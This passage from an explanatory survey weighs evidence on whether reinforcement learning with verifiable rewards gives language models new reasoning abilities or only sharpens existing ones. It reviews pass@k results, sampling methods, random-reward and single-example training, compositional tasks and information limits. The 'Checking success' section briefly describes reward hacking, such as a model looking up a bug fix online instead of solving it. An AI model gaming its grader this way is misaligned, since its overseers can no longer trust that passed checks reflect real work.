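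*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a mechanism for the losses. The vulnerable problems are those that the base model solves on between about 0.2% and 10% of attempts. The lower bound corresponds to a 40% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Near that bound, almost every group of 8 rollouts fails and gives no signal. Meanwhile, updates on other problems change the same parameters, and the model can lose the rare correct solution before RL ever reinforces it.

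Zhou tested a remedy that samples 8 answers from the base model before training on a problem. If all 8 are wrong, the method replaces the reward for that problem with a penalty for drifting from the base model. Zhou reported a score of 73.0% on Omni-MATH at 256 attempts, compared with 68.3% for ordinary GRPO and 69.1% for the base model.

The mechanism is plausible, but the data need checking. One table gives an average of 654 losses among the vulnerable problems, while another gives 201 among all problems, which is impossible if both describe the same test. One of the GRPO runs also has the same reported scores as Yue and colleagues' run, to the decimal, although it had nearly seven times as many updates and twice the batch size.

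### Sampling from a sharpened base model

If RL only reweights the base model's answers, a better way of sampling from the base model might achieve the same result without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by sampling each complete answer in proportion to the fourth power of its probability, which strongly favors answers that were already likely.

Sharpening the probabilities of complete answers differs from sampling at a low temperature, which sharpens one token at a time without regard to how each token's probability is divided among its continuations. Suppose one possible answer begins with A and has a probability of 0.4, while three begin with B and have probabilities of 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of the first token gives 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, so B remains more likely. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers gives 0.16 for A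 and 3 × 0.04, or 0.12, for B, so A becomes more likely.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate this distribution step by step:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the answer so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The algorithm keeps or rejects the new version at random, with a probability that depends mainly on how likely each version is under the base model.
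4. After ten such rewrites, the model writes the next block.

The method uses no reward, answer checker or additional training. On MATH500, it took about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

| Model and test | Base model | Low temperature | Sharpened sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
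| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA (science) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, sharpened sampling recovered 87% of RL's gain, and low temperature alone recovered 67%. Sharpened sampling also beat RL on programming, but this is weaker evidence because the GRPO models had trained only on mathematics. Phi-3.5-mini got worse at programming after RL, so a win over that model is weak evidence about effective RL. *Power-SMC* (2026) samples from the same kind of distribution 7 to 40 times faster, with similar accuracy.

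The result doesn't hold on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. On AIME 2024, sharpened sampling scored 9.6%, about the same as ordinary sampling and below the 16.7% from always taking the most likely token. On AIME 2025, it scored 13.8%, compared with 22.9% for RL. Sharpened sampling also raised the share of responses that never reached a final answer from 12% to 22%.

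Even on MATH-500, sharpened sampling added only 2 to 4 points for the three models in the study and stayed about 8 to 12 points behind RL. The gain was smaller partly because ordinary sampling in this study already used a fairly low temperature, which made the baseline stronger. Sharpening seems to explain much of RL's effect on problems that are fairly easy for the base model. Making likely answers more likely doesn't help much on harder problems, where the most likely answer is often wrong.

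### Random rewards and single examples

If RL mainly draws out existing abilities, it might work even when the reward contains little information. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct, incorrect and random rewards. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH-500 score by about 29 points, rewarding answers that matched a wrong one raised it by about 24, and rewarding at random raised it by about 21. The incorrect and random rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

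In another 2025 study, Yiping Wang and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. Its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on about 1,200 problems. The model can't have learned the methods needed for hundreds of other problems from just one, so it must already have had most of the skill.

GRPO's clipping may explain why random rewards have an effect even though good and bad rollouts get the same advantage on average. Clipping holds back unlikely tokens most, so random updates may still sharpen the model's existing preferences. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability, rather than teaching it which answers are right. In Karan and Du's experiments, lowering the temperature alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by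 19 points, so a gain of about 21 points doesn't require new knowledge.

Others suspect that the Qwen models had seen the test problems during pre-training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, shown the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest more than half the time. The researchers also repeated the reward experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems, where correct rewards produced steady improvement but random and inverted rewards did not. *Exploration vs Exploitation* used training data that its researchers believe Qwen2.5-Math had not seen. Leaked training problems may therefore not explain everything, but the test problems could still have leaked.

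*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. However, it assumes that questions the model got wrong before RL and right afterwards were leaked, which is part of what it sets out to explain.

These studies are good evidence that gains on MATH-500 by Qwen2.5 models can show very little about what RL teaches. They are weaker evidence about RL in general, because the effect often failed to appear in other models and on new problems. They also matter for interpreting the studies that found only elicitation, because many of those used Qwen2.5 and the same tests. If a base model has memorised a test, it will solve most of the problems given enough attempts, leaving few that only the RL-trained model could solve.

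### Which tokens change

Several studies from 2026 look for the places in an answer where RL changes the model's choices. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared four pairs of base and RL-trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each position in the base model's answers to MATH-500 problems, they recorded which token the RL-trained model would have preferred.

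The base model and the RL model had different first choices at only 1% to 4% of positions. At those positions, the RL model's first choice was typically the base model's second, and the differences were concentrated where the base model was uncertain. Akgül and colleagues write that RL never chose a token outside the base model's top five, but their table shows this happening at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions. The highest figure amounts to about one token in an 800-token answer.

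One experiment replaced the base model's token with the RL-trained model's wherever the two models preferred different ones. This was certain to match the RL-trained model's score exactly, and it did. Both models always took their most likely token, so replacing every disagreement reproduces the RL-trained model's answer. A more informative test made replacements only where the base model's entropy was high, without checking whether the models disagreed. This matched the full RL score for one pair of models and came close for another.

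Akgül and colleagues then trained models without the usual RL loop. They sampled a few hundred answers from the base model once, marked them as right or wrong, and trained only on the positions where the model was uncertain. The resulting models matched or beat publicly available RL-trained models on mathematics, at roughly a thousandth of the training cost. This is strong evidence that a much simpler method can replace RL of this kind. The method removes the repeated sampling but still learns from rewards, since it rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones.

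In a token-replacement test, Zhang and colleagues sampled tokens from the base model, except where its top choice differed from the RL-trained model's. There they used the RL-trained model's top choice. Replacing 4% of tokens this way raised accuracy on the AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, an increase equal to 90.5% of RL's gain. Forcing the base model to begin every answer with "Alright", the RL-trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

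Using tokens borrowed from the RL-trained model raised accuracy more than removing randomness did. When the base model used its own most likely token at the same positions, with the same opening word, accuracy reached only 14.7%. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of problems, while the RL-trained model solved 61.4%. Accuracy could therefore be raised without losing as much of the base model's variety as RL had removed.

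These answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so even 4% is about 250 tokens. If the base model had a 30% chance of picking each one, it would pick all 250 with a probability of about 10⁻¹³¹. This isn't its chance of solving the problem, because many of the choices probably affect only wording, and other sequences can also lead to the right answer. Still, changing a few tokens per hundred, each to one that was already plausible under the base model, can produce an answer that the base model would practically never write.

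### Which internal representations change

RL could also change how a model represents a problem internally. Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for this in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, using 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B taken after 200 to 2,600 RL updates. They inserted arithmetic errors into correct solutions of grade-school problems and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the errors from the model's internal activations.

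The probes did not become more accurate at later checkpoints, as they might have if RL had made the model better at recognising errors. For one type of error, their accuracy stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the variation was within the margin of error. The same method could distinguish early from late checkpoints with a score of 0.93 at the final answer, but did little better than chance at the intermediate steps. RL had changed how the model produced its answer more than how it represented the reasoning.

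The test was narrow, however. Accuracy on the first attempt rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain. The earliest checkpoint had already received 200 RL updates, so the comparison misses any earlier change. Bangera and Gupta also take a high pass@256 as proof that the knowledge was already there, but that score rose from 94.5% to 96.9% during training. The rise amounts to three of the 128 problems tested, too few to show whether RL added abilities.

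### How far the evidence reaches

All these experiments used small models by current standards. Yue and colleagues' largest had 32 billion parameters, and most of the detailed studies used models with 8 billion or fewer. In Wu and colleagues' table, the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model no longer solved 6% of the problems its starting model could solve, compared with about 1% for the two 14-billion-parameter models. The training recipes and the number of attempts also differed, so size may not be the reason, but losses at 1.5 billion parameters are a poor guide to losses in much larger models.

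The training runs were often short, too. The longest run that Yue and colleagues did themselves used about 460,000 rollouts (450 updates of 1,024 each), while R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million. More training might add abilities that a short run can't, though in this run it reduced the number of problems the model could solve. The run reused only 2,000 problems, so it can't show what would happen with many more.

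The tasks left little room for new abilities. Qwen2.5-7B already solved 96.2% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, so RL could have enabled it to solve at most 19 more of the 500 problems. Most tasks also required a single answer to a mathematics or programming problem, whereas leading laboratories also train models to use tools and work through long tasks. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current RLVR methods and suggest that larger-scale training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment could produce abilities that the base model lacks.

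## The case that reinforcement learning creates new abilities

RL has created abilities from scratch in games. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random parameters in 2017, learned only by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human at Go and chess. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such results with the claim that RL only brings out abilities a language model already has.

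The usual reply is that games are much easier to explore. A Go player has at most 362 choices per turn, while a language model may choose among 100,000 tokens, thousands of times per answer. Self-play also provides reward easily, because somebody wins every game even when both players move at random. AlphaZero learned from moves it found by searching ahead, which were better than those its network would have picked alone, and GRPO has no such search.

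This reply explains why RL on language needs pre-training first, but it is a weaker argument about what RL can do afterwards. A pre-trained model puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so it often has fewer practical choices at each point than a Go player, and it solves many problems in at least some of its attempts.

### Longer training on varied tasks

Many of the runs that showed only elicitation were short and covered one subject. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 updates on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some problems, the starting model failed every attempt and the trained model succeeded every time. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) singles out two-dimensional puzzles made of letters as the tasks where *ProRL* extended what the model could do.

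The objection is that a model can fail every attempt and still have a success rate above zero. Heavier sampling did explain some of ProRL's apparent gains. For example, the starting model could solve most of Wu and colleagues' graph-coloring puzzles when given thousands of attempts.

Even if the objection is right, a model that goes from failing all 256 attempts to succeeding every time has raised its success rate from probably no more than 1.2% to nearly 100%.

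### Combining functions the model already knows

Yuan and colleagues wanted a task that a model could not have practised in pre-training. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighboring letters, so it turns "tiheass" into "tiheas". Training had two stages:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read the definition of a function and worked out its output for a given string. Yuan and colleagues kept the correct answers, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples. The model then had to remember what each function did.
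2. RL trained the model on problems that apply one function to the output of another, such as func_2(func_16(x)). The model saw only the names and earned a reward if the final string was right.

The test problems used functions that did not appear in the RL problems, so memorising particular pairs could not help. Two control runs started from the same fine-tuned model. One used RL on single functions only. The other used the two-function problems but replaced RL with several rounds of rejection fine-tuning, in which a model generates answers and then learns to reproduce the correct ones.

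| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% | – |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% | About 15% |

The model learned to combine functions only when it was trained with RL on problems that required combining them. It could then combine three or four functions, which it had never practised, although its score roughly halved with each extra function.

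Yuan and colleagues also compared scores over many attempts. On problems with one or two functions, the advantage of an RL-trained model over the fine-tuned one shrank as attempts increased, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. With five functions, the advantage grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues conclude that earlier studies missed new skills because they trained and tested on problems that base models could already solve.

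The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. RL on the string problems alone raised accuracy on three-number Countdown puzzles from 17% to 35%. The transfer worked only if the model had already learned the basics of Countdown through fine-tuning, and failed completely otherwise.

The errors suggest that part of the gain may have come from RL restoring some of a general habit that the original Llama model already had, rather than creating a new ability. On three-function problems, the models without RL on pairs ignored the nesting more than half of the time. After RL on pairs, the model never ignored it, and most of its remaining errors came from getting an individual function wrong. All 116,000 fine-tuning examples involved a single function, which may have taught the model to stop after one. Testing the original model on nested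 functions, with the definitions visible, would show how much it lost in fine-tuning.

A study with a fully known pre-training set avoids this problem. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pre-trained a model to simplify strings of symbols one rule at a time, then used RL to reward it only for correct final answers. The model first became more reliable at applying individual rules. It then began to merge several rules into one valid step and reused these shortcuts on other problems. After RL, it solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved quickly at first but levelled off because it also produced many invalid shortcuts.

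Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result in an ordinary language model, Qwen3-4B, which they trained to simplify logic circuits. After RL, the model could find, within 16 attempts, compressed solutions that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before RL. This is some of the best evidence for new procedures, because the researchers could check every step in the symbol task and knew exactly what pre-training had contained.

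### Where combination fails

RL doesn't always teach models to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models practised pairs of mathematical skills separately, often scoring above 69% on each, but almost always failed when one problem required both. *Select and Improve* (2026) ran RL directly on chains of three to five algebra problems. RL helped substantially if fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Otherwise it didn't help at all, even though the model could solve the individual parts.

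The *Select and Improve* result conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that RL can teach a model that knows only the parts to combine them. A difference in the difficulty of the RL problems may explain the conflict. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs of parts, which their fine-tuned model sometimes solved. A model with no experience of chains may almost never complete one with three to five parts, leaving RL almost nothing to reinforce.

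Ma and Anand (2026) are more sceptical that RL creates new abilities in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. In their experiments on writing short programs, a handful of fine-tuning examples taught models to combine skills, provided no shortcut could solve the examples. Ten times as many examples that shortcuts could solve had no effect. RL preserved the ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

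In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), how well a model learned to solve Countdown problems during RL depended on the structure of the solution. The model learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and stayed weak on expressions that nest to the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)). It still generalised to more numbers and to structures it had not seen in training, so it was reusing parts of solutions rather than only writing longer ones.

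### Sudden learning

If a model never solves a type of problem, ordinary GRPO has no successful rollout to learn from. Sun and colleagues looked for a way around this using Manufactoria, a puzzle game from 2010 in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. They turned the game into a small programming language and wrote new puzzles for it. In one family of puzzles, the program has to recognize tapes that contain a given sequence of colors.

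Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in this family in 128 attempts at each. These 12,800 failures across similar puzzles imply an average success rate below about 0.02%, although bad luck could explain the failures on any one puzzle.

RL with an all-or-nothing reward made no progress. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. If one program passes 7 of 10 tests and the other seven in its group pass 4 each, the better program gets a positive advantage even though all eight fail overall. Training with partial credit alone soon stalled, with almost no fully correct programs. Sun and colleagues then continued training with the all-or-nothing reward. Fewer than 1% of programs were correct for about 450 updates, and then the success rate jumped to nearly 100%. They call this "grokking", a term for sudden generalisation after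 a long plateau.

The model may have been learning during the plateau. Each update used 768 rollouts, so even a success rate of 0.5% would give RL about four correct programs to reinforce. Steady growth from a low rate can also look sudden. If the odds of success start at 1 to 1,000 and double every 20 updates, the success rate is 3% after 100 updates, 51% after 200 and 97% after 300.

This is strong evidence that RL can take a model from practically never solving a family of problems to solving all of it. It is less clear how new the underlying idea was. Programs that recognise sequences are standard textbook material, so the model may have learned to express a known method in an unfamiliar language. Training also gave the model partial credit, which provides more information than marking each answer right or wrong.

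The same recipe failed on a harder Manufactoria family, where no program ever passed every test. Practice on some related puzzles could replace partial credit. Puzzles about matching color patterns prepared the model for the sequence family, but equally hard puzzles that treated the colors as binary digits did not.

Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After RL on separate skills, it solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined them in several new ways, up from almost none. They suggest that code is easier to combine than mathematical reasoning because a program can join two working modules. On problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising that a special starting position makes the motion repeat, the model still scored near zero.

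### The arithmetic of chained steps

Wang and colleagues point out that RL can make a long task possible just by improving each step, because the steps' success rates multiply. A ten-step task succeeds about 0.6% of the time if each step succeeds 60% of the time, but about 35% of the time if each step succeeds 90% of the time. Making each step 1.5 times as reliable therefore makes the whole task about 58 (1.5¹⁰) times as likely to succeed.

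| Steps | Success at 0.6 per step | Success at 0.9 per step | At least one success in 1,024 attempts at 0.6 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 59% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 35% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 12% | 3.7% |
| 30 | 0.00002% | 4.2% | 0.02% |

This is sharpening if one looks at the individual steps, and a new ability if one looks at the whole task. Each step was already more likely than not to succeed, and RL only made it more reliable. But the model could almost never finish a 30-step task before, and now it succeeds in about one of every 24 attempts. By the sampling criterion with 1,024 attempts, the same improvement per step counts as elicitation for a 10-step task and as a new ability for a 30-step one.

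In Wang and colleagues' experiment, where models practised only single operations, a model's accuracy on the whole chain correlated with the product of its accuracies on the individual steps (0.69 to 0.96), about as this arithmetic predicts. Despite the improvement, Llama and Gemma models got worse at some operations they had already mastered, because RL maximises the average reward and can worsen one skill while improving another. Qwen models lost much less.

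Multiplying the accuracies of single steps predicts accuracy on a chain only if the model already knows how to carry out a chain. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, RL on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, which predicts about 81% on pairs, but the model scored below 25%. It was failing to combine the functions, and higher accuracy on each one could not fix that.

### Problems that give no signal at first

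A problem on which every rollout fails can still give a training signal later, either by chance or because practice on other problems has improved the model. A model with a 1% success rate will usually fail all 8 rollouts, but if training returns to the problem 20 times, with 8 rollouts each time, it has an 80% chance of at least one success. Practice on other problems can raise the success rate per step. In the 30-step example, an increase from 0.6 to 0.9 per step raises the chance of at least one success in 8 rollouts from about two in a million to 29%.

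Developers can also penalise wrong answers when the whole group is wrong. Chen and colleagues, who tracked which problems a 7-billion-parameter model became able or unable to solve during RL, used such a penalty to test their overtraining explanation. Suppose a model gives 90% of its probability to one wrong answer and 0.1% to the right one. If a penalty cuts the wrong answer to 80% and the rest grows in proportion, the right answer doubles to 0.2%, and its chance of appearing within 256 attempts rises from 23% to 40%. The penalty doesn't identify the right answer, so it helps only if that answer gets some of the freed probability.

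Their explanation starts from how quickly pass@256 reaches its maximum. One success in 8 rollouts suggests a success rate of 12.5%, and a model with that rate would fail 256 times in a row with probability (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁵. More practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it keeps concentrating probability on a few likely answers, which can make the model lose rare solutions to other problems. As training went on, the share of problems with at least 7 correct rollouts out of 8 rose from 16% to 64%. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training set, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose by 0.4 points, while pass@256 fell by 4.6.

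Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on problems where all 8 rollouts had failed. On difficult tests, pass@256 rose above the base model's. They turned this into a method that gives most weight to such problems, some weight to those with up to 3 successes, and none to the rest:

| Pass@256 | Base model | Ordinary RL | Weighted toward failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
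| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

This is good evidence that the usual decline comes from how RL allocates its updates and that developers can avoid it. It is much weaker evidence that RL creates new abilities. The method did no better than the base model on three of the tests, and its gain on AIME was 3 problems out of 30. Failing a problem eight times also doesn't show that the model can't solve it. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a problem has a pass@256 of 90%, all 8 rollouts will fail 93% of the time.

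Cai and colleagues instead took the missing correct solutions from a stronger model. In each of three rounds, they found the problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on 20 to 43 of the stronger model's solutions, and ran RL on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, this curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. By their count, the models solved 226 of 538 problems that had been out of reach and stopped solving 38 that they could solve before.

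The comparison has no model that received the teacher's solutions without RL, so it can't separate the effect of the solutions from the effect of RL. For one model, the count lists 86 problems as unsolved before training, but the benchmark scores imply 53. The test conditions also seem to have lowered some models' scores. DeepSeek reported about 86% on AIME 2024 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, but here the model solved none of the problems in one attempt and only 16.7% in 256. If a limit on answer length caused this, part of the gain may come from learning to finish within the limit.

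### Sharpening and discovery

Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue in a blog post that RL can either sharpen or discover, depending on the set-up. They expect mainly sharpening when answers are short (under about 8,000 tokens), the training problems are narrow, and the reward is all or nothing. The model can then raise its reward just by repeating whichever solutions succeed first. In their earlier work, RL of this kind rarely solved hard problems that the starting model had failed 256 times. With added rewards for progress at intermediate steps, RL solved many of them.

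On this account, discovery comes from chaining basic skills such as proposing an answer, checking it and trying again. This works best when the model is better at checking answers than at producing them. Suppose each try is right 20% of the time and the model always recognises a right answer, but gives up after 70% of its failed tries. It solves the problem 26% of the time and reaches a tenth try only about three times in a million. If RL teaches it to continue for up to ten tries, it succeeds 89% of the time. Each try is no more likely to be right than before, but the base model would almost never have written such a long chain.

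The trained model now does within one answer what pass@10 measures over ten separate attempts, and it no longer needs an outside checker. This may look like elicitation by the sampling criterion, since the base model could also succeed within ten attempts, but it is a large gain in ability for a user who wants one reliable answer.

New abilities have appeared mostly under these conditions, although meeting them doesn't guarantee success:

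- **The model already has the parts.** Yuan and colleagues' model needed the basics of Countdown before its skill at combining could transfer. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that the way pre-training had organised the basic steps also mattered, because RL needed procedures that it could compress.
- **The training problems require combination.** *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. Training on pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 46% to 74%, compared with RL on single problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while practice on individual skills may not be enough for combination. Wang and colleagues' chains and Sun and colleagues' simulations are exceptions.
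- **Some attempts earn more than others.** The model has to succeed occasionally, or training has to supply partial credit, easier related problems or a teacher's solutions.
- **The base model leaves room for improvement.** On string problems with one or two functions, RL added little at high numbers of attempts because the fine-tuned model could already solve most of them.
- **Training continues for long enough.** Had Sun and colleagues stopped 400 updates after restoring the all-or-nothing reward, they would have seen a success rate below 1% and could reasonably have concluded that RL had failed.

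## Whether reinforcement learning can raise capability without limit

When a model has mastered one set of tasks, developers can train it on harder ones that it now sometimes solves, and they can repeat this many times, giving it new chances to make discoveries. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, expect this kind of learning to take AI far beyond human ability (*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, 2025). They argue that human text can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet, and that agents' own experience will eventually provide far more data. In their view, AlphaZero showed "potentially unlimited scalability" as its network size, amount of play and thinking time increased.

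They also acknowledge that such agents never got from simulations, where the rewards are precise, to open-ended problems in the real world. Getting there, and then improving indefinitely, depends on five premises:

1. There is always a slightly harder task that the model sometimes solves.
2. A program, or the outside world, can show whether it succeeded.
3. Developers can supply such tasks in large numbers.
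4. The skills carry over to other work.
5. The compute stays affordable.

Reinforcement learning might raise capability without limit within a single training run or across a series of runs. ScaleRL's fitted ceilings make the first unlikely for a fixed recipe, starting model and set of problems. A series of runs might keep improving even if each run levels off, because each could start from a better model and use harder tasks. Even if this is possible in principle, it might cost more than anyone would pay.

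### Finding the next task

For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that build RL environments. An environment is where a model attempts tasks, such as a code repository or a copy of a website. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested also including some tasks that the model never solves, because it can learn them after practicing on the others. Developers might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

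There is always a longer multi-step task for a model to practise, but each doubling in length requires roughly halving the error per step. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and can't undo mistakes, it completes a 35-step task 2.5% of the time. Once practice cuts the error per step from 10% to 5.1%, it completes 70-step tasks about as often. At 2.6%, it can start on 140-step tasks.

Other abilities may have no such series of gradually harder tasks. On Sun and colleagues' harder Manufactoria puzzles, for example, no program ever passed every test, even with partial credit. Self-play avoids this problem in games because an equally strong opponent keeps the success rate near 50% at any level, but most tasks outside games have no opponent.

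### How much a reward can teach

A pass-or-fail reward carries little information. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in one reward is

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 50%, a yes-or-no result carries an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1, or 1 bit, the most it can carry. At 1%, a success carries 6.64 bits because it is surprising, but a failure carries only 0.0145 bits, so the average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or 0.08 bits.

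Ord compares this with pre-training in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He estimates that each token late in pre-training provides about 3 bits, or 3 million bits per million tokens. RL provides far less:

| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Bits per million tokens, with 10,000-token rollouts | Bits per million tokens, with million-token rollouts |
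|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 47 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

Early reasoning models typically produced rollouts of about 10,000 tokens, and Ord guesses that the longest tasks now take about a million. The gap therefore grows as developers train models on longer tasks. He notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. Partial credit would raise the limit, but he doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from it.

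The main reply is that some bits improve a model much more than others. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts provided at most 5.3 million bits, if each reward carried one bit. Ord estimates that pre-training gets that much information from 1.8 million tokens, about the length of a dozen novels. Yet R1-Zero's AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, a much larger gain than one would expect from pre-training on another dozen novels.

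Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, explains the difference in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Most of what a model learns from predicting text has nothing to do with any particular task, while a reward concerns only whether the model did the task. As evidence, he points out that fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts works less well than RL, even though fine-tuning provides a target at every token. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model wrote those tokens itself and the same pass-or-fail check selected them, so they contain no more outside information than the rewards do.

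Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who had earlier made an argument like Ord's, now sees a possible advantage in how little information RL provides. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), he suggests that RL changes a model only as much as success requires, so the model forgets less of what it already knew.

Rewards carry information as long as success is neither certain nor impossible, so the information argument doesn't set a ceiling on skill at any one task. But it does suggest that learning many unrelated things through RL would take a lot of compute. Millidge agrees that RL can move a model only a short distance from where it starts and could not teach it language from scratch. In his account, developers close the remaining gap with mid-training on examples similar to the RL tasks.

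### Checking success

Silver and Sutton argue that human ratings cap a model's performance, because the model can't learn a better strategy if the raters don't recognise it as better. They propose rewards based on measured results instead. A fitness assistant, for example, could learn from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

A reward based on measurements can be misleading too. A drug that slows the heart would lower resting heart rate without making anyone fitter. Silver and Sutton suggest adjusting the reward over time based on users' satisfaction, which brings back human judgment, but only after people have seen the results.

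Program-based graders have similar faults. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. A model asked to fix a bug might, for example, look up the solution online or find a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Software can also pass every test and still be badly designed.

Grader errors matter more as tasks get harder. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. If the model solves half of its tasks, about 2% of the rewarded answers are wrong. If it solves only 1%, about 66% of the rewarded answers are wrong, and RL mostly reinforces the errors the grader misses. A grader that works well on today's tasks may therefore be useless on harder ones.

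### Tasks that nobody can replay

Dwarkesh Patel argues that RL needs tasks that are easy to repeat as well as easy to check. RL compares many attempts from the same starting point, which is simple for a coding task because each attempt can have its own copy of the code. He thinks this helps explain why AI has improved more slowly at operating a computer than at coding. Checking whether an agent ordered the right item is easy, but a real shop won't let a thousand agents practise on its checkout page. According to Barber and Denain, Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site.

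Computer use is an imperfect test of the argument because, as Patel notes, high-quality data with images is also much scarcer in pre-training, and video quickly fills a model's context window. He expects rapid progress once coding models can build accurate copies of websites and applications themselves.

The problem is harder for tasks such as starting a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. The outcome can take months or years, and nobody can rerun events with one decision changed. R1-Zero's training collected about 650 batches of rollouts, each from the latest version of the model. If the results of each batch took a month to arrive, the run would take about 54 years.

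One reply is that a model may not need to practise such work directly. According to Patel, labs are betting that RL on millions of tasks in thousands of environments will teach a general ability to plan, recover from mistakes and learn within a single session. Patel himself expects models to learn from their work after release. After a long session, developers could train the model so that its predictions without the session's history match those it makes with the history. This method needs no answer checker and gives a training target at every token.

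He also considers a more speculative method, in which a model builds a simulation of its situation and practises in it. EfficientZero, an earlier game-playing system, would probably beat a human novice after two hours on an unfamiliar Atari game, because it played dozens of imagined games for every real step. But the real world is much harder to simulate than a video game. If either method works, further progress would depend on more than current RLVR.

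### The supply and quality of environments

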